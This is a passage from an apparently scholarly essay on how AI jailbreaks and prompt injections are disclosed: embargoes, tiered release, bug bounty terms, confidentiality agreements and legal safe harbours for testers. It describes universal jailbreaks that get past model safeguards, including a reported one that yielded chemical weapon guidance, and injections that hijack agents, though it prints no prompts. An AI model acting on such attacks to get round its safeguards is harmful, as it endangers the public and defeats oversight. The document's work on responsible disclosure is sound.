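Jailbreaks may also be so common that hiding one achieves little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. If attackers can quickly find another jailbreak, a long embargo on one mainly protects the developer's reputation. The finding also means that fixing one jailbreak makes the model only slightly safer. Publication can still do harm, because a ready-made jailbreak helps people who lack the skill or patience to combine techniques themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

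Current figures for how long to keep a finding secret come mostly from software. Barton-Cooper and Gleave refer to the older custom of a "few months" embargo, and Lent and colleagues recommend telling the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication. Both are reasonable starting points, but data on how long developers take to block or repair AI weaknesses would be a better basis. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish these times for each model.

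It would also make sense to tie the deadline to a particular measure, because the parties could disagree about whether a filter, for example, counts as "the fix". For the bank's jailbreak, the consultant could agree to publish a general description once the developer has installed a filter, or on a final date if the filter never comes. The developer could continue to work on the model afterwards.

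### The case against relying on secrecy

An old rule in computer security comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a secure military cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy gets hold of it. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) ask what AI developers can learn from this tradition. Their paper is mainly about openness in how AI systems work, but it also covers publishing attacks.

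They concede that hiding a system's design can help, because an attacker first has to work out what the defender already knows, but they object to relying on secrecy. A company that relies on it may feel safer than it is, and it loses the help of outsiders who would have spotted its mistakes.

Hall and colleagues repeat the familiar argument that keeping an attack secret doesn't stop a hostile person from finding the same weakness. They add that publishing it teaches the designers of other systems what to avoid. But they say that a good attack paper offers some insight or remedy beyond the attack itself, and that security researchers generally prefer to disclose in stages.

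Kerckhoffs's rule is harder to apply to a language model than to a cipher. An army can replace a leaked key and keep using the same cipher machine. But if a model's safeguard works only while nobody knows a certain trick, the developer must build another safeguard when the trick gets out. Such a safeguard is weak, as the rule implies, but the rule doesn't settle whether a finder should publish the trick while millions of people still use the model.

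The educational benefit of publication also depends on someone acting on what they learn. Hall and colleagues cite Schneier, who defends full disclosure but cautions that open source code is safer only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. The same should apply to jailbreaks. Publication helps most if other developers can test their own models against the attack and respond, and least if only attackers learn from it quickly.

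### When the answer itself is dangerous

A published software exploit becomes less useful as people install the patch, but instructions for a chemical weapon remain useful even if the model that wrote them never does so again. A finder therefore has to treat the jailbreak separately from the answers it produced. The jailbreak may no longer need to be secret once the developer has blocked it, but dangerous answers should stay secret indefinitely.

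In *No Safety Without Standards*, Lee (2024) compares accounts of past jailbreaks to biological research whose results could help someone cause an outbreak. On this view, describing a method can be an information hazard, meaning true information that helps people do harm. The comparison is convincing for methods that still work and give access to dangerous knowledge, but much less so for jailbreaks that only make a chatbot swear or that developers have thoroughly blocked.

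The imitation experiment by Peng and colleagues gives another reason to withhold exact prompts. Their language model needed only one successful example of a strategy to write many attempts in the same style. Attackers could use a model the same way, so publishing one working prompt may give them hundreds. Defenders can generate variants too, but they don't need the prompt to be public if the finder has sent it to them.

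Withholding the details of a finding stops outsiders from reproducing it, so they cannot check the claim. A finder may exaggerate the danger of an AI's answer that contains mistakes, and a developer may dismiss an accurate one as harmless. Lent and colleagues add that missing code hurts defenders more than attackers, because criminals will make the time to rebuild an attack and busy defenders may not. This is a good reason to share code with defenders, but it doesn't require making the code public.

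### Publishing in tiers

Tiered release gives different readers different amounts of detail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a simple version for developers' testing programmes, in which secrecy agreements would cover harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer has installed a fix or the disclosure period has ended.

In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) tested three commercial models and one local model for patterns in which they turn hidden or indirect hints into a harmful plan or program. He published the test procedure, the scoring rules, summary results and edited prompts. Where a model had written something close to a working attack, he replaced system commands, file locations and similar details with blanks but kept the order of the steps, so readers can see how the failure develops.

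The full transcripts are in a restricted archive. Peer reviewers can see them in confidence, and affected companies can use them to reproduce the failures and test their repairs. Schwarz also offers both groups a cryptographic commitment, which lets them check that everyone received the same record. In the usual form of this technique, the researcher runs the archive *D* through a hash function *H* to get a short fingerprint *h* = *H*(*D*). Anyone who later receives an archive *D′* can compute *H*(*D′*) and compare it with *h*. With a good hash function, it is practically impossible to construct a different archive with the same fingerprint.

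Researchers could publish the fingerprint openly as well, since it reveals almost nothing about a large archive. For a single short prompt, they should add random text before computing the fingerprint, because otherwise someone could guess likely prompts and test each one against it. A matching fingerprint proves only that nobody has altered the record since the researcher fingerprinted it, and does not prove that the transcripts are real.

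Deciding who may see the restricted part is harder. Schwarz makes that decision himself, and access is automatic only for peer review and the affected companies. A university group that wants to repeat his experiments cannot be sure of getting the transcripts. This may be acceptable for one researcher's archive, but it would be a serious obstacle if much of the evidence on AI safety were held this way.

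### What language researchers report

Lent and colleagues looked at whether researchers who study attacks on language technology follow the customs of computer security. They searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of papers in the field, for the word "security" combined with terms for particular kinds of attack. They left out "attack" and "defense" as search terms to avoid influencing the results. They then checked titles and abstracts for relevance and kept 80 peer-reviewed papers, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024.

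They recorded whether each paper discussed ethics, mentioned possible misuse, provided code and reported coordinated disclosure, among other things. They read the sections where such statements usually appear, then searched the rest of the text for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company".

None of the 80 papers declared coordinated disclosure, and 41 did not discuss ethics. About 36% provided no usable code. Some papers on defences described their work as risk-free, while another warned that attackers could study its defence to get around it.

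The sample of 80 papers contained no cases of disclosure. If the sample were random and the true disclosure rate were above about 3.7%, the chance of finding no cases would be less than 5%. The sample was not random, but it included 70 of the roughly 200 papers on the subject that the team could identify at the field's main venues.

Some of these researchers may have warned a company without mentioning it in the paper. Many had nobody to warn, because they attacked simple models they had trained themselves. Others used BERT or RoBERTa, older language models from Google and Meta that many people still use. Lent and colleagues think flaws in these two could in principle be disclosed, but it is hard to say what either company would do with a report. The lack of any mention is more worrying in papers on attacks against newer commercial models, including OpenAI's. A fairer test would count only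 papers about products whose vendor could still act on a warning.

The survey also left out preprints and security conferences, so it missed some of the best-known attacks on commercial models. Lent and colleagues do mention one, in which researchers extracted part of a commercial model, told OpenAI, and published after the company had reduced the risk.

They suggest that scale is part of the explanation, because language researchers are expected to test their methods on many models and coordinated disclosure requires a personal exchange with each vendor. They advise researchers who can carry out coordinated disclosure to contact the parties 60 to 90 days before publication and to say in the paper that they did. They also advise researchers to release code where appropriate and to explain why if they don't. In their view, anyone who thinks the code is too dangerous to release should also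 ask whether to publish the attack at all. That advice is worth considering, but tiered release is another option, in which researchers publish the paper and give the code only to defenders.

Security researchers have more practice at reporting disclosure, though not necessarily at explaining their choices. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024. The papers that discussed ethics focused on ethics board approval, protecting human subjects and responsible disclosure. They rarely weighed the harms of publishing against the benefits, which is the judgement needed for a dangerous jailbreak.

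### Ethics rules at the 2026 security conferences

Unlike a survey, a conference can enforce its recommendations, because it decides which papers to accept. USENIX, an association that runs one of the four leading conferences, required every paper for its August 2026 Security Symposium to include an appendix on ethics. The appendix had to identify everyone the research or its publication might affect, describe the possible harms, and explain why the researchers went ahead. USENIX also reminds researchers that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish.

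Under its rules, researchers should tell the responsible party about a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, unless they can show that waiting is better for users or for people in general. If they have told nobody by the time they submit the paper and give no convincing reason, the conference may reject it. They must name those they informed and report the outcome. For widespread vulnerabilities, the conference suggests reporting through a coordinating organisation.

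These rules matter for AI because the conference's subjects include jailbreaks, prompt injection and attacks that recover training data. Under the 2026 rules, the researchers who recovered training data from ChatGPT might have had to explain why they waited 30 days after recognising it to tell OpenAI. The delay has a plausible explanation, since they were still working out what they had found, but the rules make the researchers responsible for giving it.

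The conference also expects researchers to share the code and data behind their results with reviewers at submission. They may hold material back, for example to stop others from using an attack before defences are in place, but they must give the reason. This allows tiered release but makes it harder to withhold evidence just for convenience.

The conference's calendar incidentally affects embargoes. Submissions for the second round closed on 5 February 2026, and the papers appeared on 12 August, so a vendor that heard from the researchers before submission had at least 188 days until official publication. Accepted papers from the first round normally appeared earlier, but their authors could ask the conference to hold them until August. Researchers can post a paper online sooner, so a vendor still needs an agreed date.

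Other conferences have similar requirements. The template for ACM CCS 2026, another of the four, refers authors to the USENIX policy for detailed guidance. Financial Cryptography and Data Security's *Ethics and Etiquette* adapts its rules, including those on vulnerability disclosure, from a third leading conference, IEEE Security and Privacy. In Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*, one researcher says that many colleagues used to think about risks only when writing the paper, and that the rules now push them to consider risks while planning the work.

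It is less certain that mandatory statements improve decisions. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, analysed 99 calls for papers and interviewed 20 members of the security field. They found that requirements still differ between the four conferences and change from year to year. When USENIX first made ethics sections mandatory, for 2025, it rejected more than 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. Several interviewees feared that too many rules would lead researchers to merely comply, asking a language model to write the section.

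Conference rules also apply only to people who want to publish an academic paper. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many jailbreakers post their findings on X rather than keep them secret indefinitely under a developer's bug bounty.

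## The house rules AI developers set for outside testers

Developers write their own bounty terms, including the ones that lead some jailbreakers to publish on X instead. "House rules" is a convenient name for these terms. They set what outsiders may test and how, where they must send a finding, what they must keep secret, when they may publish and what they earn. No published standard for AI testing appears to have that name, nor does any proposal appear to use the phrase in this sense.

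People were asking developers for such rules before most developers had any. *Recommendation*, a blog post written when Twitter users were competing to make Bing's chatbot misbehave, urged AI companies to adopt bug bounties and responsible disclosure from computer security. It asked each company to explain how to report misbehaviour, how long to wait before going public and what it would pay, and to have somebody read the reports. It also asked for "clear-but-incomplete guidance" on what is worth reporting, so that people would not file reports on minor failures such as each pair of numbers a chatbot cannot multiply.

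### What the rules contain

Anthropic's May 2026 rules for its security bug bounty are a fairly complete example. They cover Anthropic's infrastructure and code. They exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers, which Anthropic asks finders to email to a separate address.

Testers must use accounts registered through HackerOne, the platform that hosts the bounty, and mark their traffic with their user name. They may not break into other people's accounts, deceive staff or disrupt the service. They may exploit a weakness only as far as needed to prove it exists, and may not keep any data they come across. Anthropic pays only for the first reproducible report of each problem, and treats several vulnerabilities with one cause as a single finding. A report that only leads Anthropic to correct its documentation can earn $100.

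Anthropic supports the finder's right to publish and asks to coordinate the timing. But it also asks finders not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until it confirms in writing that they may. It sets itself no deadline for confirming, whereas CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days whether or not the vendor is ready. Anthropic promises never to restrict finders from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other companies. It also promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and, on certain conditions, not to sue.

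A bounty hunter accepts the developer's terms as written and usually earns nothing unless they are the first to find a vulnerability, whereas a consultant hired by a bank under ISECOM's rules can negotiate the contract and is paid whether or not they find one.

### How 264 vendors treat AI reports

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. Many companies advertise AI but use little of it, so the researchers took their sample from nine product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each vendor's policy on bounty platforms, through search engines, on the vendor's website and in *security.txt* files, which tell visitors where to report a vulnerability. They found documents for 168 vendors. The other 96, or 36%, had no public way to report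 any kind of vulnerability.

Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI risks. Piao and colleagues divided what these vendors wrote about AI into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. To check the labels, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 passages. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

About 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and 8% gave only a contact address. Model providers did much better than average, with only 8% lacking a reporting channel, compared with 68% of vendors of data science and machine learning platforms.

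Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 vendors into three groups:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** Nine of these actively encourage AI reports and explain what they want, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Another 29 simply add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI, keep AI flaws out of the main programme but offer another address for them.
- **Silent (115 vendors).** Their policies do not mention AI flaws. For 49 of them, the platform that hosts the policy lets finders file a report under an AI category, but finders cannot tell whether the vendor will accept it.
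- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** Seven of these explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 are the vendors with no reporting channel at all.

The word "restrictive" is misleading for most of the last group, because a company with no address for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind has not taken a position on AI. Piao and colleagues suggest that many such vendors are young firms that put growth before security. "Proactive" can also mislead, because a vendor may welcome some AI reports and still refuse reports of jailbreaks, as Google does. The proactive vendors and the seven refusals add up to 53 vendors whose policies mention AI, five more than the 48 reported elsewhere in the paper, but the difference is too small to matter much.

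Vendors most readily accept AI reports that resemble ordinary security bugs. Improper access to data was in scope for all nine vendors that mentioned it, and actions beyond a user's permissions were in scope for all eight that mentioned them. Among vendors that mentioned each of the other issues, prompt injection was in scope for 10 of 14, model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) for nine of 10, harmful output for 10 of 22, jailbreaks for three of 11 and hallucinations for one of seven. These numbers are small, and the great majority of the sample stated no position.

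Vendors most often excluded types of AI flaw on the grounds that they had no demonstrable impact (eight vendors) or were expected behaviour (seven). Five said such flaws could not be reproduced reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The first point holds when a chatbot insults a user who asked it to, but not when it helps the user attack somebody else.

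Model extraction threatens the vendor's own property and leaked data harms its customers, whereas the victims of a jailbreak may have no connection with the vendor. Vendors may therefore mostly want to hear about harm to themselves, or they may prefer reports of leaks because leaks are easier to verify and repair than jailbreaks. The study's evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations.

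Of the 33 programmes that published their rewards for AI findings, 20 used the same scale as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more than they did for most ordinary findings of similar severity, and four paid less.

### Policies, incidents and research

Piao and colleagues also asked whether vendors' policies match the failures that people report and the attacks that researchers study. They linked 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to 47 of the vendors. They then compared both the incidents and the policies with papers from the four leading security conferences of 2020 to 2024. (The abstract gives 260 papers and the description of the method 359.)

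Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents and misinformation for 15%, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. The conference papers were closer to the policies than to the incidents, since over half covered technical attacks such as altered inputs, poisoned training data and model extraction.

The policies also came late. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample stated that such attacks were in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Tripadvisor was the first of these vendors to mention AI flaws, when it excluded them from scope in December 2018.

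The mismatch in subject is more convincing than the delay, because a vendor can accept reports of AI flaws under general terms long before it rewrites them. Cursor, for example, fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code on a user's computer, although its policy did not mention AI. The incident figures are also biased, because journalists are more likely to notice a false or offensive answer than a quietly repaired leak. Even so, the gap between 41% of incidents and 5% of vendors is hard to explain by bias alone.

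Offensive answers do not necessarily belong in a bug bounty. Piao and colleagues do not recommend including them, but ask vendors at least to monitor such problems through a dedicated reporting channel. That seems right, since such a channel could reveal the kind of pattern that Coordinated Flaw Disclosure is meant to find.

### Current rules on jailbreaks

The study covers policy changes up to August 2025, and several large developers have changed their rules since then. The table gives the latest known terms for each, with dates.

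| Developer and date | Jailbreaks accepted | Secrecy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology (July 2026) | Universal ones, from approved applicants | Confidentiality agreement | Up to $50,000 |
| Anthropic, biology (May 2026) | Universal ones, from approved applicants | Confidentiality agreement, even after a fix | Up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks (August 2026) | Those that affect Claude Fable 5, from anyone | No agreement; finder coordinates publication date | None |
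| Google (October 2025) | None; feedback buttons instead | | None |
| SpaceXAI (March 2025) | None in the bounty; email address instead | | None |
| Meta (August 2026) | None | | None |

OpenAI's position has changed the most. In 2024 it told finders that model safety issues do not fit well in a bug bounty because they are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. Its largest known jailbreak reward is now for such an issue. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 July that its bounty for biological risks would become a permanent private programme, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. From 28 July only GPT-5.6 was in scope, and OpenAI said it would tell participants about later changes.

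OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the round that opened in April 2026, required participants to find a single prompt that made the model answer five biology questions in a new chat without triggering OpenAI's moderation. The full reward went only to the first person who succeeded. A second finder with an equally good but different method might get a smaller award or nothing, and the confidentiality agreement would still apply to them.

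Most AI flaws outside biology go to the public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March. It covers problems that can cause real harm but aren't security vulnerabilities in the usual sense, such as agents that obey an attacker's hidden text or take harmful actions. It excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time.

This threshold saves a lot of work. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes how hard it is to check a report when staff cannot tell whether it is wrong or the behaviour appears only about once in a hundred attempts. An analyst would need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing such a behaviour (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95). For a behaviour that appears half the time, five attempts are enough. But the threshold excludes some serious attacks. If 1,000 agents read a web page containing a prompt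 injection that works one time in ten, it would hijack about 100 of them.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* resembles OpenAI's biology bounty. Participants look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the filters on Anthropic's most advanced model across a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic gives them free access to a test version and pays for each new universal jailbreak in proportion to how detailed and accurate the resulting answers are.

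Anthropic treats jailbreaks for cyberattacks differently. After the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 and the model returned, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit such jailbreaks through HackerOne. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit one without a confidentiality agreement. Finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors.

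Google excludes jailbreaks from its paid programmes. SecurityWeek reported in *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* that the reward programme for AI vulnerabilities Google opened in October 2025 did not cover jailbreaks, prompt injections or alignment issues. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, explained that users should report content problems through the feedback buttons in Google's products, because these record details such as the model version and the user's context.

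The explanation makes sense for a single bad answer but is much weaker for a universal jailbreak, where Google needs to know the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a method, no confirmation that anyone had received the report and no way to follow up. A separate form for legal complaints warns users that Google may take no action.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, develops the chatbot Grok. The bounty rules that X published in March 2025 exclude "model issues" and refer finders to a safety email address. xAI's own instructions offer $250 to $20,000 for security bugs and list the same address for jailbreaks and prompt injection. Barton-Cooper wrote to this address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak. He enclosed redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a highly destructive chemical weapon, and received only an automated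 reply. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Meta also excludes jailbreaks.

If a developer turns a finder away, the finder can try to sell the jailbreak to a third party. Mozilla runs a bounty program called 0DIN that covers several companies' models. Its *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards. That is at most a fiftieth of OpenAI's top reward for biology, but much less dangerous jailbreaks can qualify for 0DIN's bounty.

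Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, a help page that was online in January 2026, offers a form on which anyone can report a universal jailbreak for biological threats. But Anthropic does not explain there whether it will reply, whether the finder may publish or whether the finder risks a ban, so a cautious researcher could reasonably decide that the form is not safe to use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem only slightly when they write that a researcher who is not accepted into a bounty, or does not want to stay silent permanently, has nowhere to safely report a jailbreak for biological or similar weapons.

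### The case for confidentiality agreements

The developers' main argument is that a jailbreak leaked before they have blocked it could help someone build a weapon. A legally binding promise gives them more assurance than a finder's goodwill.

Biology bounties also involve secrets that ordinary bug reports do not. Anthropic shares its test questions with participants and forbids them to reveal the questions or any details of its filters. The questions could show people which knowledge Anthropic considers most dangerous, and a description of the filters could help them design an attack. These programmes would be hard to run without some secrecy.

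Barton-Cooper and Gleave report Anthropic's warning that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. If developers are willing to pay $35,000 or $50,000 because the findings stay secret, secrecy may keep some jailbreaks out of criminal hands. None of the developers has published evidence on how often this happens.

### The case against them

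Critics mainly object that testers' duty of confidentiality has no end date and, unlike an ordinary embargo, continues after the flaw is fixed. Participants in Anthropic's bounty may say that it exists and that they take part in it, but they may not disclose any jailbreak without permission, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 round covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

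The duty also binds only the participants. Anthropic may use, share and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them. It could therefore announce that it has defeated a jailbreak, while the person who found it would not be allowed to say that a slight variation still works.

A universal jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but the other companies may never hear of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements leave it unclear whether a finder may warn them, and add that agreements with no end date also prevent disclosure to governments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have agreed to share such information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, so the developer that receives a report can pass on a warning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the extent of this sharing made public.

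The bank's consultant could face the same problem. Suppose they had found their jailbreak through Anthropic's bounty a year before the bank hired them to test a chatbot built on the same model. If they tried the jailbreak and it worked, ISECOM's rules would require them to report it to the bank, but the bounty's terms would forbid them to disclose it. Unless Anthropic consented, they would have to skip what might be the most useful test they knew.

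Secrecy may also put off the people developers most want to attract. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement merely to tell an organisation about its faults, especially when they may not get paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found similar objections in a Hacker News discussion of OpenAI's bounty, where one user with relevant interests called signing "a lot to ask". A few comments cannot show how many capable testers stay away. OpenAI and Anthropic could help show this by publishing how many of the people they accept decline to sign.

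### A limited agreement

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep confidentiality agreements but limit them according to their tiered scheme, so that finders could eventually describe their work in general terms. They also want explicit exceptions that let a finder notify government institutions and report a jailbreak to every developer whose models it affects.

This version keeps full prompts secret even after a fix, which addresses the strongest part of the developers' argument. The public seems much less likely to be harmed by learning that someone got past a model's biological safeguards in March and that the developer needed six weeks to respond. Disclosing this would embarrass the developer, but it would also help customers and governments judge how well the safeguards work.

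Barton-Cooper and Gleave's exceptions need more detail. They do not specify which governments a finder may notify, and some states might want a jailbreak for their own purposes. Naming the permitted agencies would solve most of that problem. "General terms" is also vague, because a skilled reader may be able to reconstruct a simple method from a one-sentence description. The finder and the developer could agree on the wording beforehand, provided the developer cannot delay its answer indefinitely.

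Anthropic's channel for cyberattacks already works largely along these lines, which makes it harder to argue that the limited version is impractical. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe Anthropic is more open there because of government pressure, not because the risk is smaller. Anthropic set up the channel after the government had shut down access to Fable 5, which supports their view. But the nature of the risk could also have influenced the decision, because defenders can repair software once they know how a model would attack it, and there is no comparable fix for people's vulnerability to a new pathogen. Anthropic also pays nothing for these reports, so it has less to offer in return for silence.

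### Whether fear of liability makes developers ignore reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest another reason why reports go unanswered. If someone uses a model to cause harm, the victims may sue its developer for negligence, and a written warning about the weakness would help their case, so the developer may prefer not to acknowledge the warning. The two authors present this as a possibility and support it with legal scholarship and OpenAI's position on a bill.

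The legal scholars warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits can deter a developer from documenting risks, because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". This incentive is plausible for records that developers create themselves. But when an outsider emails a report, the record exists whether or not the developer replies. Ignoring the report could worsen the developer's position in court, since victims could argue that it was warned and did nothing. The incentive is stronger earlier, when a company decides whether to open a channel for such reports.

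The bill, SB 3444, was meant to limit developers' liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI. OpenAI testified in favour of it in April 2026 and withdrew its support after public criticism, while Anthropic opposed it from the start. OpenAI's initial support shows that it cared about liability, but not that it ignored any reports. If fear of lawsuits were the main influence on how developers treat jailbreak reports, OpenAI should be among the least willing to receive them, yet it raised its reward for them three months later. A defender of the theory could reply that the confidentiality agreement keeps those reports out of public view, although it would not necessarily keep them out of a court case.

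The vendor study does not fit the theory well either. Companies that provide models probably have the most to fear from a lawsuit over mass harm, yet only 8% of them had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms. This comparison is only suggestive, because larger companies can afford more security staff. It also covers channels for vulnerabilities in general, so a developer that has one may welcome reports of stolen data but avoid reports of jailbreaks.

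The report to SpaceXAI is the only unanswered one that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe in detail, and an understaffed safety team would explain the silence as well as fear of liability would. Internal messages disclosed in a lawsuit could provide direct evidence of that fear, for example if they showed lawyers telling staff not to reply. Without such evidence, fear of liability is a plausible reason for some developers' silence, but the practical difficulties that vendors themselves mention, such as flaws that are hard to reproduce or fix, have better support.

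## Legal protection for good-faith testing

Testing a model that runs on a developer's servers normally requires an account, and opening one means accepting the developer's terms of service. Most terms forbid users to seek harmful output or get around safeguards, which a search for jailbreaks involves. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found such prohibitions at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and other companies. A finder who ignores them may lose the account and could, in principle, face a lawsuit.

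### What an outside tester risks

The best-documented risk is losing the account. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They describe one case, in which an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

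Researchers often need the account they test with for other work, so the threat of a ban can influence what they study. Longpre and colleagues report that some choose milder attacks than they would like, or share their findings only with close contacts. They base this on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and acknowledge that it leaves out people who were too worried to start, so it may understate the problem. Much of the research has used Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers can download them and run them on their own computers without risking a ban. But results from a downloaded model may not apply to the hosted products that most people use.

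Two American laws could support a lawsuit against a good-faith tester. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. How either law applies to a jailbreak is uncertain, since the attacker usually just types text into a service that is open to them. Longpre and colleagues cite no case of an AI developer suing a good-faith tester, but they note that OpenAI, in its motion to dismiss the New York Times lawsuit, alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

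A consultant who tests a bank's chatbot also puts the bank at risk. If the developer mistakes the test for abuse and suspends the bank's account, the bank's customers lose the chatbot.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. To qualify, a researcher must meet three conditions:

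- they access a computer only to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, and do so in good faith;
- they work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public;
- they use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices, machines or online services, or of the people who use them.

Someone who looks for vulnerabilities in order to extort money from the owners does not qualify, even if they call it research.

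The third condition mentions safety, but the first covers only security flaws and vulnerabilities. An attack that makes an agent leak files clearly meets the first condition. A jailbreak might not, for the same reasons that it might not deserve a CVE identifier. Tests for racial bias, false medical advice or copied artwork fall outside the definition, because a model can fail in these ways without a security breach. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief lawyer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, as saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department to explain how the policy applied to AI systems.

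However, research outside the definition is not automatically a crime. Under the same policy, violating an access restriction in a website's terms of service does not by itself justify federal charges. The department concentrates on people who have no authorization, or who knowingly enter a part of a computer that is closed to them, such as another user's email. A researcher who asks a chatbot a thousand questions about fictional job applicants is in neither group. The gap in the definition therefore seems less dangerous than it first appears for most tests of a model's answers. It matters more when a test also involves something like a break-in, such as getting past a technical barrier to reach an unreleased model.

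Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing charges under the CFAA. If the specialists advise against charges, the prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes obtain approval. This makes a careless prosecution less likely, but the policy is only an instruction to prosecutors, and the department can replace it, as it replaced its 2014 policy. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the policy also does not affect civil liability, so a company can still sue a researcher whom prosecutors decline to charge.

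### The two halves of a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues want developers to close these gaps with voluntary promises. They extend the department's idea of good faith from security research to any investigation of unwanted behaviour, including output that the developer's usage policy forbids.

The legal half of their safe harbour is a promise not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows the developer's disclosure policy. The developer would:

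- make no DMCA claim over getting around technical measures;
- treat the research as authorized under the CFAA;
- waive any terms of service that would prohibit it, for that research only;
- make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if somebody else takes legal action.

The developer must not be the only judge of good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question in their promises to security researchers. Such a promise gives little comfort to a researcher whose finding would embarrass the company, because the company can withdraw it when the researcher most needs it.

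The technical half protects researchers' accounts. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers, and would not restrict research merely because it might damage the company. It could still suspend an account by mistake, but would have to offer a transparent appeal and restore the account if the research proved to be in good faith. This half may matter more to academics than the legal one, because developers have suspended accounts, while good-faith testers have so far mostly feared lawsuits rather than faced them.

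Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to decide which researchers get access. In the first, universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance and give them access through the organisation's own account, and the organisation is responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. The developer no longer decides which researchers to approve, although Longpre and colleagues admit that it could still choose only friendly partner organisations. In the second, the developer keeps control of access but publishes its criteria, answers applications within a fixed time and gives reasons, preferably with independent review of appeals.

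In return, researchers accept duties much like those in an ordinary vulnerability disclosure policy. They test only in-scope systems, report vulnerabilities promptly, and avoid disrupting the service or harming users. If they come across other people's data, they stop, report it immediately and delete their copies. They keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would be illegal.

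### Rules of engagement in the 2025 proposal

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by 34 specialists in law, security, machine learning and related fields, develops the proposal further. It focuses on third-party testers, who have no contract with the developer. The developer's staff are first parties, and its contractors are second parties. The consultant is therefore a second party to the bank but a third party to the model's developer.

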